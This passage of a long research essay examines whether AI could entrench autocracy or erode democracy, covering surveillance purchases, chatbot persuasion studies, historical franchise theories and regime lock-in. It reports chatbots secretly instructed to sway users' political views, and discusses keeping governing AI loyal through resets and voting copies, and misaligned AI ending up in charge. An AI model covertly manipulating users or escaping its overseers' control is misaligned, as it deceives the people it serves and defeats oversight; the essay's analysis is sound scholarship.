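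The evidence that these purchases work is much weaker. Autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest tended to hold elections that were less free and fair afterwards. But so did those that bought American systems, although that estimate is less certain. The researchers don't claim that the technology caused the decline. A ruler who has decided to tighten control may both buy cameras and rig elections.

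They also counted how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that had bought the most Chinese AI during unrest, one did, compared with five of the other 23. The difference looks large, but only six countries became consolidated democracies. Even if the purchases had no effect, there would be about a one in nine chance that at most one of the six was a heavy buyer.

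Surveillance cameras are also of limited use to a government that can't act on what they record. Steven Feldstein, writing for the United States Institute of Peace, argues that digital repression can transform state control in countries with strong security agencies, such as China and Russia. He expects it to have less effect in countries such as Bangladesh and Uganda, whose security forces are less disciplined. A Chinese surveillance system may therefore work less well in countries that import it than in China.

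### How far chatbots can change minds

AI might also help a regime last longer if it could persuade people to support it. Chinese developers already have to train chatbots to refuse some political questions, and the effect is visible abroad. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The center is part of a government competing with China, so it may not be impartial. Its audit also shows only what users read, not whether they believe it.

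Experiments on persuasion measure belief more directly. The strongest results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants discussed a British policy question by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. On a 100-point scale, the AI changed their views by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. The debaters had researched the topics and included four world champions.

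The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. It answered almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had been coached on its methods. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. But among people questioned again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

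A second experiment seems to contradict the first. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. Some of the chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Eight weeks of this changed opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point in a yes-or-no vote, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation changed it by 21 points.

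The covert effect was smaller partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in the covert group never encountered it. The covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations across the whole group and an estimated 0.068 among people who received the argument, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Rarity therefore explains about a twofold difference, and a roughly fivefold difference remains.

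Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the length of the argument. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 for the open one. That fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on how many claims the AI can make. Timing may also matter, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but often measured the covert arguments' effect days or weeks later, when it may have faded. The two studies are therefore compatible, since AI can be very persuasive in a long conversation about one subject, but people rarely have such conversations without setting out to.

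An autocrat could use chatbots to influence people deliberately. Velez and colleagues found that people who used the covert chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and less willing to keep using it, and they argue that this limits what a company can do. A government that controls every available chatbot has less reason to worry about losing users. It could require students or officials to discuss the ruling party with an AI every week, which would be more like the open conversation than the covert one.

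Neither experiment tested whether weekly repetition would stop the effect from fading, or whether arguments that change people's minds about a policy would also make them loyal to a government they dislike. People under that government might also pretend to agree. The experiments therefore give some support to Amodei's fear of AI propaganda, but they fall far short of showing that AI could brainwash most of a population.

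### What a ruler loses by silencing critics

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI could make autocrats' decisions worse. Autocrats already get bad information because critics keep quiet and officials report what their superiors want to hear. An AI that learns from this information will repeat its errors, and a ruler who trusts the AI may become more confident in a mistaken policy.

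This argument concerns a different kind of information from Xu's claim that surveillance keeps rulers better informed, although the two seem to conflict. A camera can help police find a person who organises protests, but the ruler can't use it to learn that a factory is poisoning a river if local officials have hidden the evidence. Xu also accepts that more repression could make people hide their opinions better, and thinks rulers may therefore conceal some of the repression.

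The Chinese government may tolerate some reports about local protests to manage this problem. Beraja and colleagues note that some scholars think such reports help Beijing learn what local officials are hiding. AI might partly replace these reports by analysing records that are harder to fake than opinions, such as electricity use, hospital visits or satellite images. But the ruler would still need someone willing to say that the policy caused what the records show. Bad decisions can also weaken a government for years before they bring it down, so an autocracy could be both badly informed and hard to overthrow.

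The people who run the surveillance system are another danger to the ruler. Xu argues that digital surveillance reduces the need for many informers and for soldiers to put down protests, which lowers the risk of a military takeover. But it also gives more power to the few people still needed. The head of the KGB helped remove the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. A security chief with AI could read every general's messages and decide which ones the ruler sees. A ruler could divide the system between rival agencies, as many autocrats divide their armies, but each agency would then know less. The secret loyalties that Forethought fears in American military AI would also endanger autocrats.

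Citizens can use AI as well. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with better-funded opponents, and a dissident can run an open-weight model without a company's permission. It is uncertain whether this helps citizens more than rulers. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which technology helps both protesters and a government that represses them in advance, and finds that it could strengthen the government overall. The model shows that this result is possible but does not estimate how often it happens.

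The government has an advantage over activists because it controls the networks. An activist with a good chatbot still has to send messages through telephone companies, which the state can order to block them, and AI can't free activists who are jailed. But CFR's *How Dictators' Digital Dilemma Constrains Leaders' Choices* points out that online movements sometimes succeed anyway. Many governments also want foreign investment, which gives them a reason not to shut the internet down completely.

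### From cameras to machines that replace police

These studies measured cameras, databases and chatbots that a state used alongside human police. Amodei and others who fear permanent repression are thinking of AI that could also do the police's work, so the evidence can't simply be extended to that case. In the statistical model in *AI-tocracy*, four extra standard deviations of police AI would remove the effect of unrest-prone weather, but this assumes that the relationship stays linear beyond the range of the data. More capable AI might suppress unrest much more than this extrapolation implies, or protesters might adapt.

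In the most relevant study, Beraja and colleagues found that local police hired fewer people a year after buying facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is evidence that AI reduces an autocrat's need for human enforcers, which is central to Amodei's argument. But the police still needed people to interpret the results and make arrests, and those people could refuse.

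Sheikh Hasina fled Bangladesh in August 2024 because army commanders decided that their troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew. Her government had cut off the internet during weeks of protest, and its forces had killed hundreds of people. Better surveillance might have helped her police arrest the organisers earlier, but it would not have made the soldiers shoot. Only armed machines could have replaced them, and researchers can't yet measure how much such machines would help a ruler, because no government has replaced its army with them.

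## Can democracy survive if states no longer need workers and soldiers?

Sheikh Hasina lost power because she needed soldiers who were unwilling to shoot. Some scholars think much of democracy came about in a similar way, because rulers needed ordinary people to work, fight and pay taxes, and feared what they might do if denied the vote. If that is right, machines that work and fight could undermine established democracies as well as strengthen autocrats.

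### Why rulers gave up power

In the nineteenth century, wealthy elites in several Western countries gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this to prevent revolution. Temporary payments would not have been enough, because the elites could stop them once the unrest ended. The vote was a more believable promise of redistribution, since voters could keep taxing the rich afterwards.

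In a simplified form of their model, a poor person earns w a year, and taxes on the rich can add at most g. An elite that keeps power pays this only in years when revolt is possible, which happens with probability q. If b is how much people value next year's income relative to this year's, then the elite's promise during a crisis is worth as much as a steady yearly income of:

w + g × [1 − b × (1 − q)]

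Suppose the poor earn 10 a year, the transfer from the elite is 4, the poor value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, and a revolution would be worth 12 a year to them. Democracy pays the transfer every year, so it is worth 14. Without democracy, the elite can promise the transfer only in years when revolt is possible. If that is one year in ten, the promise is worth 10.76 a year, and the poor will revolt unless they get the vote. If it is eight years in ten, the promise is worth 13.28, and the elite can keep power by paying. A strong labour movement can therefore delay democracy by making revolt possible more often. Acemoglu and Robinson think this helps explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party and an early welfare state, did not become a full democracy until 1919.

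The model implies that if AI surveillance only made chances to revolt rarer, an autocrat's promises would become less believable, and the next real threat of revolt would be more likely to win people the vote. Rulers could safely refuse all concessions only if AI made revolt not worth attempting even at the best moment. In the example, AI would have to cut the value of a revolution to poor people from 12 to below the 10 they earn without one.

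British history fits the theory fairly well. Riots preceded the reform of 1832, and riots in Hyde Park preceded the reform of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes then rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. Rival explanations fit less well. Enlightenment ideas had spread across Europe long before Germany and Sweden became democratic, and the Conservatives who passed the 1867 reform lost the next election, so the reform was a poor way to win votes.

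Fear of revolution is hard to measure, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a proxy for it in Europe from 1820 to 1938. A revolution in one country was associated with 75 percent higher odds of suffrage reform in neighbouring countries, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. If a country normally had a 3 percent chance of reform in a given year, that would raise it to about 5 percent. News of a revolution also spreads democratic ideas, so fear may not be the whole explanation. But Przeworski (2009), in *Conquered or Granted?*, used worldwide data and also concluded that the poorer classes had won the vote by fighting for it.

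Mass armies may have given ordinary men another kind of leverage. *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) compares two explanations. Governments might have offered the vote in exchange for military service. If so, conscription should have the most effect during a war, and only on men's voting rights. Or governments might have feared the armed men they had gathered. In that case, conscription should have the most effect when the troops come home, and should lead to other democratic reforms too.

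The data cover 1,371 country-years in which some men still lacked the vote, and 47 extensions of male suffrage. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime, and had no clear link to women's suffrage or other democratic reforms. This supports the idea that states exchanged the vote for military service, but it also suggests that soldiers did not necessarily get a government that voters could remove.

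Countries have also democratized without mass war. Britain had no conscription when it widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Sweden stayed out of the First World War and became fully democratic around the time it ended, although by then revolution in Russia and unrest in Germany had frightened Swedish conservatives. So Sweden is evidence against the theory that states extend the vote in exchange for military service, but it is consistent with the theory that elites extend it because they fear revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that British women got the vote mainly because social values changed.

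Treisman's *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), which covers every democratization since 1800, poses a more serious challenge. Treisman finds that theories in which rulers choose to share power, whether to prevent revolution or to motivate soldiers, help explain at most about a third of the cases. In more than two thirds, rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes that weakened their hold on power. Citizens' leverage may still have mattered in those cases, because a ruler loses power through a mistake only if somebody can take advantage of it. A dictator who loses an election he called needs soldiers to help him ignore the result, and if he had machines instead, he could survive more mistakes.

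### Five thousand years of dictatorship

States have existed for about five thousand years, and for most of that time nearly all of them were dictatorships. A few small Greek states came close to democracy, but only for a couple of centuries. Widespread democracy is only about 200 years old, and trends of that length often reverse, although some, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer.

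If we know only that the trend is 200 years old, and treat today as a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least another T years is 200 / (200 + T). That is 80 percent for 50 years and 17 percent for 1,000. This rule is very crude, but it shows that democracy's short history gives more reason to doubt its survival in the distant future than over the next few decades.

Economic history gives a more specific reason to worry, because industrialisation made democracy less threatening to elites and riskier for them to refuse. Landowners had a lot to fear from democracy, because a majority could divide up their estates, which they could not move abroad. Factories are harder to divide and easier to relocate, and their owners benefit when taxes pay to educate workers. Industrial workers also live close together in cities, where they can organise, and their strikes disrupt long supply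 chains.

Full automation could reverse both effects. Owners would not need to bargain with strikers, or governments with conscripts. Machines could break up protests. People without wages would depend on redistribution, and the rich would gain nothing from paying for it. On this view, democracy has flourished in the period between industrialisation and automation.

The argument explains why elites might want to end democracy, but not how they would do it. Nineteenth-century elites already controlled the government and had to decide whether to share that control. In a democracy that automates, voters would start with control of the government and could tax or regulate the owners of the machines while voters still had bargaining power.

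Democracy is already in decline. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, use ratings from the V-Dem project, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. At the end of 2025, 74 percent of the world's people lived in autocracies and 26 percent in democracies, compared with 50 percent each in 2005. Only 7 percent lived in liberal democracies, after the United States lost that status in 2025. (It still counts as an electoral democracy, and its elections have so far remained largely unaffected.)

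The decline looks smaller if every country counts equally. There were 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, though the number of democracies could be from 74 to 95 because some countries are close to the dividing line. The average country's score for liberal democracy has fallen 10 percent from its peak in 2012, while the average weighted by population has fallen 30 percent from its peak in 2003. The difference comes from declines in very populous countries such as India.

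These figures can't show that AI is weakening democracy. Both averages peaked years before anyone could use today's chatbots, and a country's score does not separate the effect of AI from that of a war, a recession or an ambitious president. The figures can't test the argument about automation either, because governments in 2025 still needed workers and soldiers. But democracy declined even while governments needed their citizens, so being useful to the state is not enough to protect them.

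### Did democracy win because it worked better?

Democracies may also have spread because they outcompeted autocracies. In a paper for the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, describes democracy as an evolutionary advantage that transformative AI could remove, for five reasons:

- Rulers would need fewer soldiers and educated workers, so they would have less reason to share power.
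- Autocrats could process information and make decisions better than before.
- AI could favour whoever is least scrupulous about using it.
- Military AI could protect autocrats from coups and make autocracy less costly.
- Inequality could grow, giving the rich more to lose from majority rule.

The evidence on wartime conscription supports the claim about soldiers, but the claim about workers is less certain. Von Knebel notes that the benefits of mass education take decades to appear and that any one factory owner gets little of them, so employers had only a weak reason to support it. Countries still compete for skilled AI engineers, but that gives governments a reason to please a small elite rather than the whole electorate.

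Von Knebel disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson about revolt, because there is little correlation across countries between a heavily armed population and democracy. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007 and still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. But guns are a poor measure of people's ability to revolt, which also depends on strikes, how many people take part and whether soldiers change sides. Cheap autonomous drones might one day let citizens credibly threaten revolt again, though they would also arm terrorists.

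Von Knebel thinks the advantage democracies are most likely to lose is their better handling of information because, as Harari argued in 2018, AI could make it efficient to process information centrally. That seems too confident, because more processing power would not remove the fear of telling rulers the truth that Farrell, Newman and Wallace describe.

There is little evidence that autocracies will have fewer scruples than democracies about using autonomous weapons. Von Knebel expects this, but gives Gaza as the example of automated weaponry already in use. Israel's army uses it there, and Nord and colleagues classify Israel as an electoral democracy.

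Democracies have won a disproportionate share of their wars, and automation would remove only some of the likely reasons. Machines could make up for an autocrat's unmotivated soldiers. But elected leaders may also choose their wars more carefully, because opponents can object and voters can punish a defeat, and automation would not change that. Military AI would protect an autocrat from coups only if the people running it stayed loyal. Democracies may lose little protection by ending conscription, since Ingesson and colleagues found no sign that conscript armies had prevented coups. However, the alternative to conscripts was professional soldiers, who could also refuse orders.

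Many economists expect AI to increase inequality, but some research finds that it has no effect or even narrows pay gaps within occupations. Von Knebel's fear depends more on who will own the computing power. If computing power is like oil, a fixed source of wealth that needs few workers, a country could grow rich without becoming more democratic.

Von Knebel also concentrates on transitions that rulers led or helped along. If Treisman is right that most rulers were trying to prevent democracy, this focus leaves out much of the history most relevant to whether AI could help rulers prevent it.

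### Losing influence without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that citizens could lose control of a democracy through many ordinary decisions to use AI, without anyone suddenly seizing power or deciding to end it. This could happen even if each AI system did what its owners asked. Citizens have influence over a state because they vote and because it depends on them, and Kulveit and colleagues think the dependence may matter more than the vote.

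If 80 percent of a government's revenue comes from taxes on people's wages and spending, a general strike quickly becomes a crisis for the government. If 80 percent comes from taxes on AI companies, the same strike threatens at most the other 20 percent. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income and have less need to listen to their citizens. The government would depend on the AI companies, so the leverage that citizens lost might pass to the companies' owners.

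States could replace lost wages by taxing companies and paying everyone an income. Citizens who once funded the government would then depend on it, and a government could threaten to cut off payments to its opponents. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that redistribution would solve the economic problem but make people rely even more on the state remaining democratic.

Law could change in a similar way. Officials might use AI to draft and interpret rules until citizens needed AI to understand them. Elected politicians might also come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, and even to tell them what the law already is. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on how the country is governed.

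International competition makes this hard to stop. A country that kept people in charge of its army, economy and administration might fall behind one that did not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore expect national limits on AI to work only temporarily unless countries coordinate, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the outcome. As in Lasswell's garrison state, citizens could lose their influence at home because their country is competing with a foreign rival.

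*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. This is a weakness because mass unemployment might lead voters to slow AI down while they still could. Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, treats the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI as a "tail risk", an unlikely but very harmful outcome. Kulveit and colleagues consider the risk substantial, and neither side has a way to measure it.

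### Too much state or too little

AI could also make governments too weak to protect freedom. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) uses Acemoglu and Robinson's later idea of a "narrow corridor" between two kinds of state. A "despotic Leviathan" is strong enough to suppress society, and an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to keep order or protect rights. Liberty survives in the corridor, where state and society are each strong enough to restrain the other. The corridor is narrow because both keep trying to gain power and new technology can suddenly favour one of them.

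AGI could help the state by making laws cheaper to enforce. Laws often depend on officials ignoring trivial violations. Tesla's self-driving software learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, and in 2022 American regulators made the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues think such strict enforcement would seem draconian if applied to human drivers. A government that could detect every minor offence could also choose which opponents to prosecute for them.

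But companies, criminals and ordinary citizens could use AI to hide money, invent identities or produce more activity than regulators could follow. Private groups might organise so effectively with AI that people stopped relying on the government. Even a government with good AI might fail to use it. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud-detection system correctly identified fake firms, but officials followed up slowly and inconsistently because they had no clear process.

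This complicates Kulveit and colleagues' account, since a government that can't collect taxes from AI companies would hardly become independent of its citizens. It also makes weakening the state a risky way to protect democracy, because citizens need a government strong enough to regulate the owners of AI, as well as courts and elections strong enough to restrain that government.

### What might keep voters in charge

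Institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that elites cannot take the vote back, and argue that people are hard to exclude once they have the vote and have formed parties. Britain stopped conscripting men in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither withdrew the vote. Retired people still vote and collect pensions, though they neither work nor fight. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and its democracy score is still among the three highest in the world, although von Knebel cites research that oil-based economies are more likely to slide into authoritarianism.

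These examples are encouraging, but none of them tests full automation. Britain and the United States still needed volunteers for their armies, Norway still taxes wages, and retired people have working relatives who would object if retirees lost the vote. Constitutions also depend on judges, officials and soldiers willing to uphold them, and in Forethought's scenarios AI replaces some of those people.

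Citizens might instead live off shares in AI companies, which would make them less dependent on government payments. But courts and police enforce ownership, so shares protect people from the government only if the government obeys the courts. Influence based on property would also be unequal. Under Britain's property rules, even after the reform of 1832, 813,000 people could vote and some 23 million could not. Owning AI systems that the government needed could give people more leverage than shares, because they could withdraw the systems as workers withdraw their labour. This would work only if the government could not seize or replace the systems.

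AI might also improve self-government directly. Bullock and colleagues think it could help millions of citizens contribute to public consultations, in which very few now take part. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests fast enough to keep up with other machines. Both ideas would help a government that wants to know what its citizens think, but neither would force an unwilling government to act on their views. Kulveit and colleagues also warn that giving voters more direct power could make the state more vulnerable to AI that manipulates voters' opinions.

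## Could a political regime be made permanent?

Machines that replace workers and soldiers might help a ruler survive crises that brought down earlier governments. Some researchers think AI could even make a regime last forever. They call it lock-in when a regime or a set of values becomes nearly impossible to change for a very long time.

The economist Bryan Caplan described the danger of a permanent regime in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the fullest technical case, arguing that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. It says much less about whether anyone would build them. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), thinks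 some people probably would, because rulers have tried to entrench themselves throughout history.

### Six ways to lose power

Regimes have ended because a leader died, the elite split, the people revolted, a foreign army won, the rulers stopped believing in their own system, or the economy failed. Often several of these happened together.

Caplan considers succession the weak point of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao both governed until they died, but Nikita Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan thinks the two dictators might still be in power if medicine had kept them in peak condition. MacAskill imagines a digital version, in which Stalin uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues argue that each copy of a human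 mind would pursue its own happiness and might fight the others. This risk would be especially high with Stalin, who killed many of his closest colleagues.

Ordinary dictatorships usually survive a leader's death in office. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) reports on Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor's study of all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived the following year in 87 percent of cases, compared with 43 percent when leaders left in other ways. But the dictators who died in office had ruled for 16 years on average, and the others for only seven, according to Good Authority. Many of those who died in office had probably already built secure regimes. A count like this also treats the Soviet regime as surviving Stalin's death, because the Communist Party kept power, even though his death made an enormous difference to people in the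 labour camps. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

Elite splits and revolts become dangerous when soldiers and officials change sides, and loyal AI doing those jobs would not change sides. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme case in which a separate AI watches each person all the time. They estimated that, at 2022 prices, renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost $10 an hour, which comes to nearly $88,000 a year for each person watched. Few governments could pay that, but the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade. They also doubt that a dominant government would need to watch everyone so closely.

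Caplan doubts that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet government kept the country afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Reformers at the top ended its rule, and street cameras would not have identified them. He worries more about brain scans, docility drugs and genetic tests that might stop secret sceptics from rising through the party. AI officials would be easier to screen than human ones. Their owners could run copies through thousands of simulated crises, inspect their internal computations, and reset any whose loyalty seemed to have changed.

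Communist officials lost faith in their system partly because they travelled abroad and saw that people there were richer and happier. A ruler could replace such officials with AI. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks people may eventually choose the preferences of biological children too. If all of a dictator's subjects had been designed to support him, he would not need secret police.

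Economic failure is the least convincing item on the list. Caplan observes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao starved millions, and that reform began when conditions were comparatively good. In his account, poverty mattered mainly because party elites could compare their country with richer ones. AI might make a dictatorship prosperous, but a dictatorship could also stay poor and survive if it did not depend on hungry people for its army or taxes.

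### How low the yearly risk must go

If a regime has the same chance, h, of collapsing every year, its chance of lasting T years is:

(1 − h)^T

The historical record gives a rough idea of h. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes over 4,587 country-years between 1946 and 2010. If every one of them had collapsed in that time, the rate would have been about 6 percent a year. Some were still in power in 2010, so the true rate was lower. Ancient empires did better. A sample of 41 lasted 220 years on average, according to Discover Magazine's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, which works out at about 0.45 percent a year. (An empire could change its regime several times without ceasing to exist.)

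| Yearly chance of collapse | Half are gone after | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11 years | 0.2% | practically none |
| 2% | 34 years | 13% | 1 in 600 million |
| 0.45% | 154 years | 64% | 1% |
| 0.07% | 990 years | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% |

For a regime with a 2 percent risk of collapse each year, AI would have to prevent about 28 of every 29 collapses to give it an even chance of lasting 1,000 years. An even chance of lasting a million years would require a yearly risk below one in a million.

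Removing most causes of collapse would not make a regime permanent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the 2 percent annual risk of collapse consists of 0.5 percentage points each for elite splits and revolt, 0.3 each for a leader's death and defeat in war, and 0.2 each for lost belief and economic failure. If AI removed every cause except defeat in war, half of such regimes would still be gone after about 230 years, and only 5 percent would last 1,000 years.

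Real risks also change with age. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer et al., 2023) found that the risk of a premodern state ending rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, which allowed some states to last for millennia. Advocates of the lock-in argument expect the risk to fall from the start, as the regime gets better at protecting itself. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". A government might secure itself for ten years, use those years to secure the next 20, and use those to secure the next 40.

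Whether a government could become permanent this way depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 5 percent in the first period and halves in each period after that, the government has a 90 percent chance of never losing power. If the risk stays at 5 percent per period, the government will eventually fall, but because each period is twice as long as the one before, it still has a 60 percent chance of lasting more than 10,000 years. A ruler could therefore start making a regime permanent before having the technology to finish doing so.

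Autocracy can also outlast any particular autocratic regime. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the collapses they recorded led to another autocracy. China had emperors from 221 BCE to 1911, yet Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg calculate in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that half of all reigns ended within about ten years. Rulers and whole dynasties fell during those two thousand years, but their subjects did not gain the right to choose the next ruler.

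### The problem of neighbours

A regime that has made itself safe from its own people can still lose a war or fall so far behind other countries that it has to change. For a time, Japan was isolated enough to suppress the use of guns almost completely, but its government rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

Caplan argues that this leaves a totalitarian government with a dilemma. If it allows contact with freer countries, its future leaders may lose faith. If it isolates itself, as North Korea and communist Albania did, it misses out on new ideas, and its neighbours eventually become strong enough to remove it. A world government would not face this choice, because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. A few totalitarian states that divided the world among them, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, would also avoid it, since each would only have to keep up with other stagnant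 societies.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. He lowered this to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it fell to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his figures would imply roughly a 20 percent chance of a single world government. He admitted he was guessing, but the gap between the two estimates shows how much his fear depends on rival countries disappearing.

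Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications would prevent the country from keeping a monopoly on the technology for long enough to do so. He wrote this before AI systems helped to build their successors. MacAskill, like advocates of the dominance doctrine, expects an intelligence explosion to turn even a small lead into dominance.

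Even world dominance may not make a regime permanent. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulated premodern states and found that about 30 percent collapsed from within, while rivals annexed the rest. The largest empires had few rivals able to invade them, but all collapsed from within. In the model, they collapsed because their elites grew too large for the positions available. The result shows that an empire can outgrow its enemies without becoming stable, but it is weak evidence about AI because a state with AI officials might avoid that particular problem.

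A regime could also survive without ruling the world if attacking became much harder than defending. In the past, castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage only until attackers found a way around them. MacAskill thinks such an advantage could last indefinitely once there were no important weapons left to invent, but nobody knows when technology would reach that point. Two rivals might also build armies of AI and robots to enforce a treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's systems.

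### Locking in a democracy, or a mixture

The technical argument applies to democracy as much as to tyranny. Finnveden and colleagues list making future decisions democratically among the goals that an AI could preserve. An institution could resist every source of change except those it endorses, such as elections or moral debate. Some stability of this kind may even be necessary, because a democracy that can change in any direction could become a permanent dictatorship.

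MacAskill describes how a government might make its regime permanent by training an AI to understand and enforce a constitution, storing copies in many places, and regularly reloading the original to check whether later versions had departed from it. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means. But Madison owned slaves and the constitution of 1787 protected slavery, so an AI that enforced the founders' original bargain would have blocked abolition. If voters could amend anything, however, they could abolish their own elections. The designers would have to decide which rules later generations may change, and a mistake could last a very long time.

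A stable balance between countries would preserve whatever mixture of regimes existed when it began, including the repressive blocs that Amodei fears.

Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely. By this definition, an American or Chinese victory in an AI race could lock in important features of the future even if the winner's government later changed completely. MacAskill cares more about which values persist than about which regime does, so evidence that regimes keep falling does not fully address his concern.

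### Where the machinery could fail

The plan depends on AI that stays loyal. Computers can store a goal without error by keeping many copies and correcting any that become corrupted. Interpreting the goal is harder, because an AI that runs a country has to keep learning, and what it learns may change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose resetting systems often, having older versions supervise newer ones, and letting several copies vote. If each of three copies independently had a 1 percent chance of making a disloyal decision, a majority would do so about 0.03 percent of the time.

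That calculation fails if the copies share a flaw. Three copies of one model might all misread the same unusual situation, and adding a thousand more copies would not help. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving the copies different summaries of a problem, and say a very cautious institution could ban philosophical debate or new technology to avoid situations that might change its values. They admit they cannot rule out every source of drift. A government that stopped all progress would also need to be sure that its rivals had stopped too.

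*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they will be unable to predict, align or punish their AI systems, and because automation will leave more citizens redundant and disaffected. But if a regime can control its AI, disaffected citizens are less of a threat, since people whose labour nobody needs have little power against a loyal machine army. If it can't, the regime might fall to its own AI rather than to its people. Finnveden and colleagues think that failing to align AGI would probably end with misaligned AI in charge, which would not be a victory for the citizens.

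AI might not end disputes over succession, because its designers still have to tell it whom to obey. If it obeys one person, the dispute returns when that person dies or becomes incapacitated. If it obeys whoever holds an office, rivals will fight over the office and over who lawfully holds it. The problem disappears only if the AI governs by itself, and few dictators would probably give up power to allow that.

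Unexpected shocks could also keep a regime from being permanent. Finnveden and colleagues are confident that a dispersed AI civilisation with its own energy supply could survive earthquakes, pandemics and most asteroid strikes. They are less sure about computer security, because a hack might do more damage in a world that had centralised its power. The archaeologist Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the study of premodern states, says in Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) that droughts and catastrophes are often just triggers, and that a society's internal condition determines whether they bring it down. Rulers who silence their critics may misjudge that condition, for the reasons Farrell, Newman and Wallace give.

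Claims of permanence also have a poor record. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years. Marxist governments claimed that history was on their side, and most of them are gone. These failures are good reason to distrust rulers who promise to last, but they are weaker evidence about rulers with a technology that no earlier ruler had. Even Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, called his argument's treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*.

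The danger is not negligible even if AI probably would not make a regime permanent. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that AI leaves a regime's yearly risk of collapse at 2 percent, and a 10 percent chance that it cuts the risk to 0.01 percent. The regime then has about a 9 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years, almost entirely because of the second case. To argue for a much lower figure, a sceptic has to show that the second case is very unlikely, and the fall of past regimes is only indirect evidence of that.

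### What the length of the future adds

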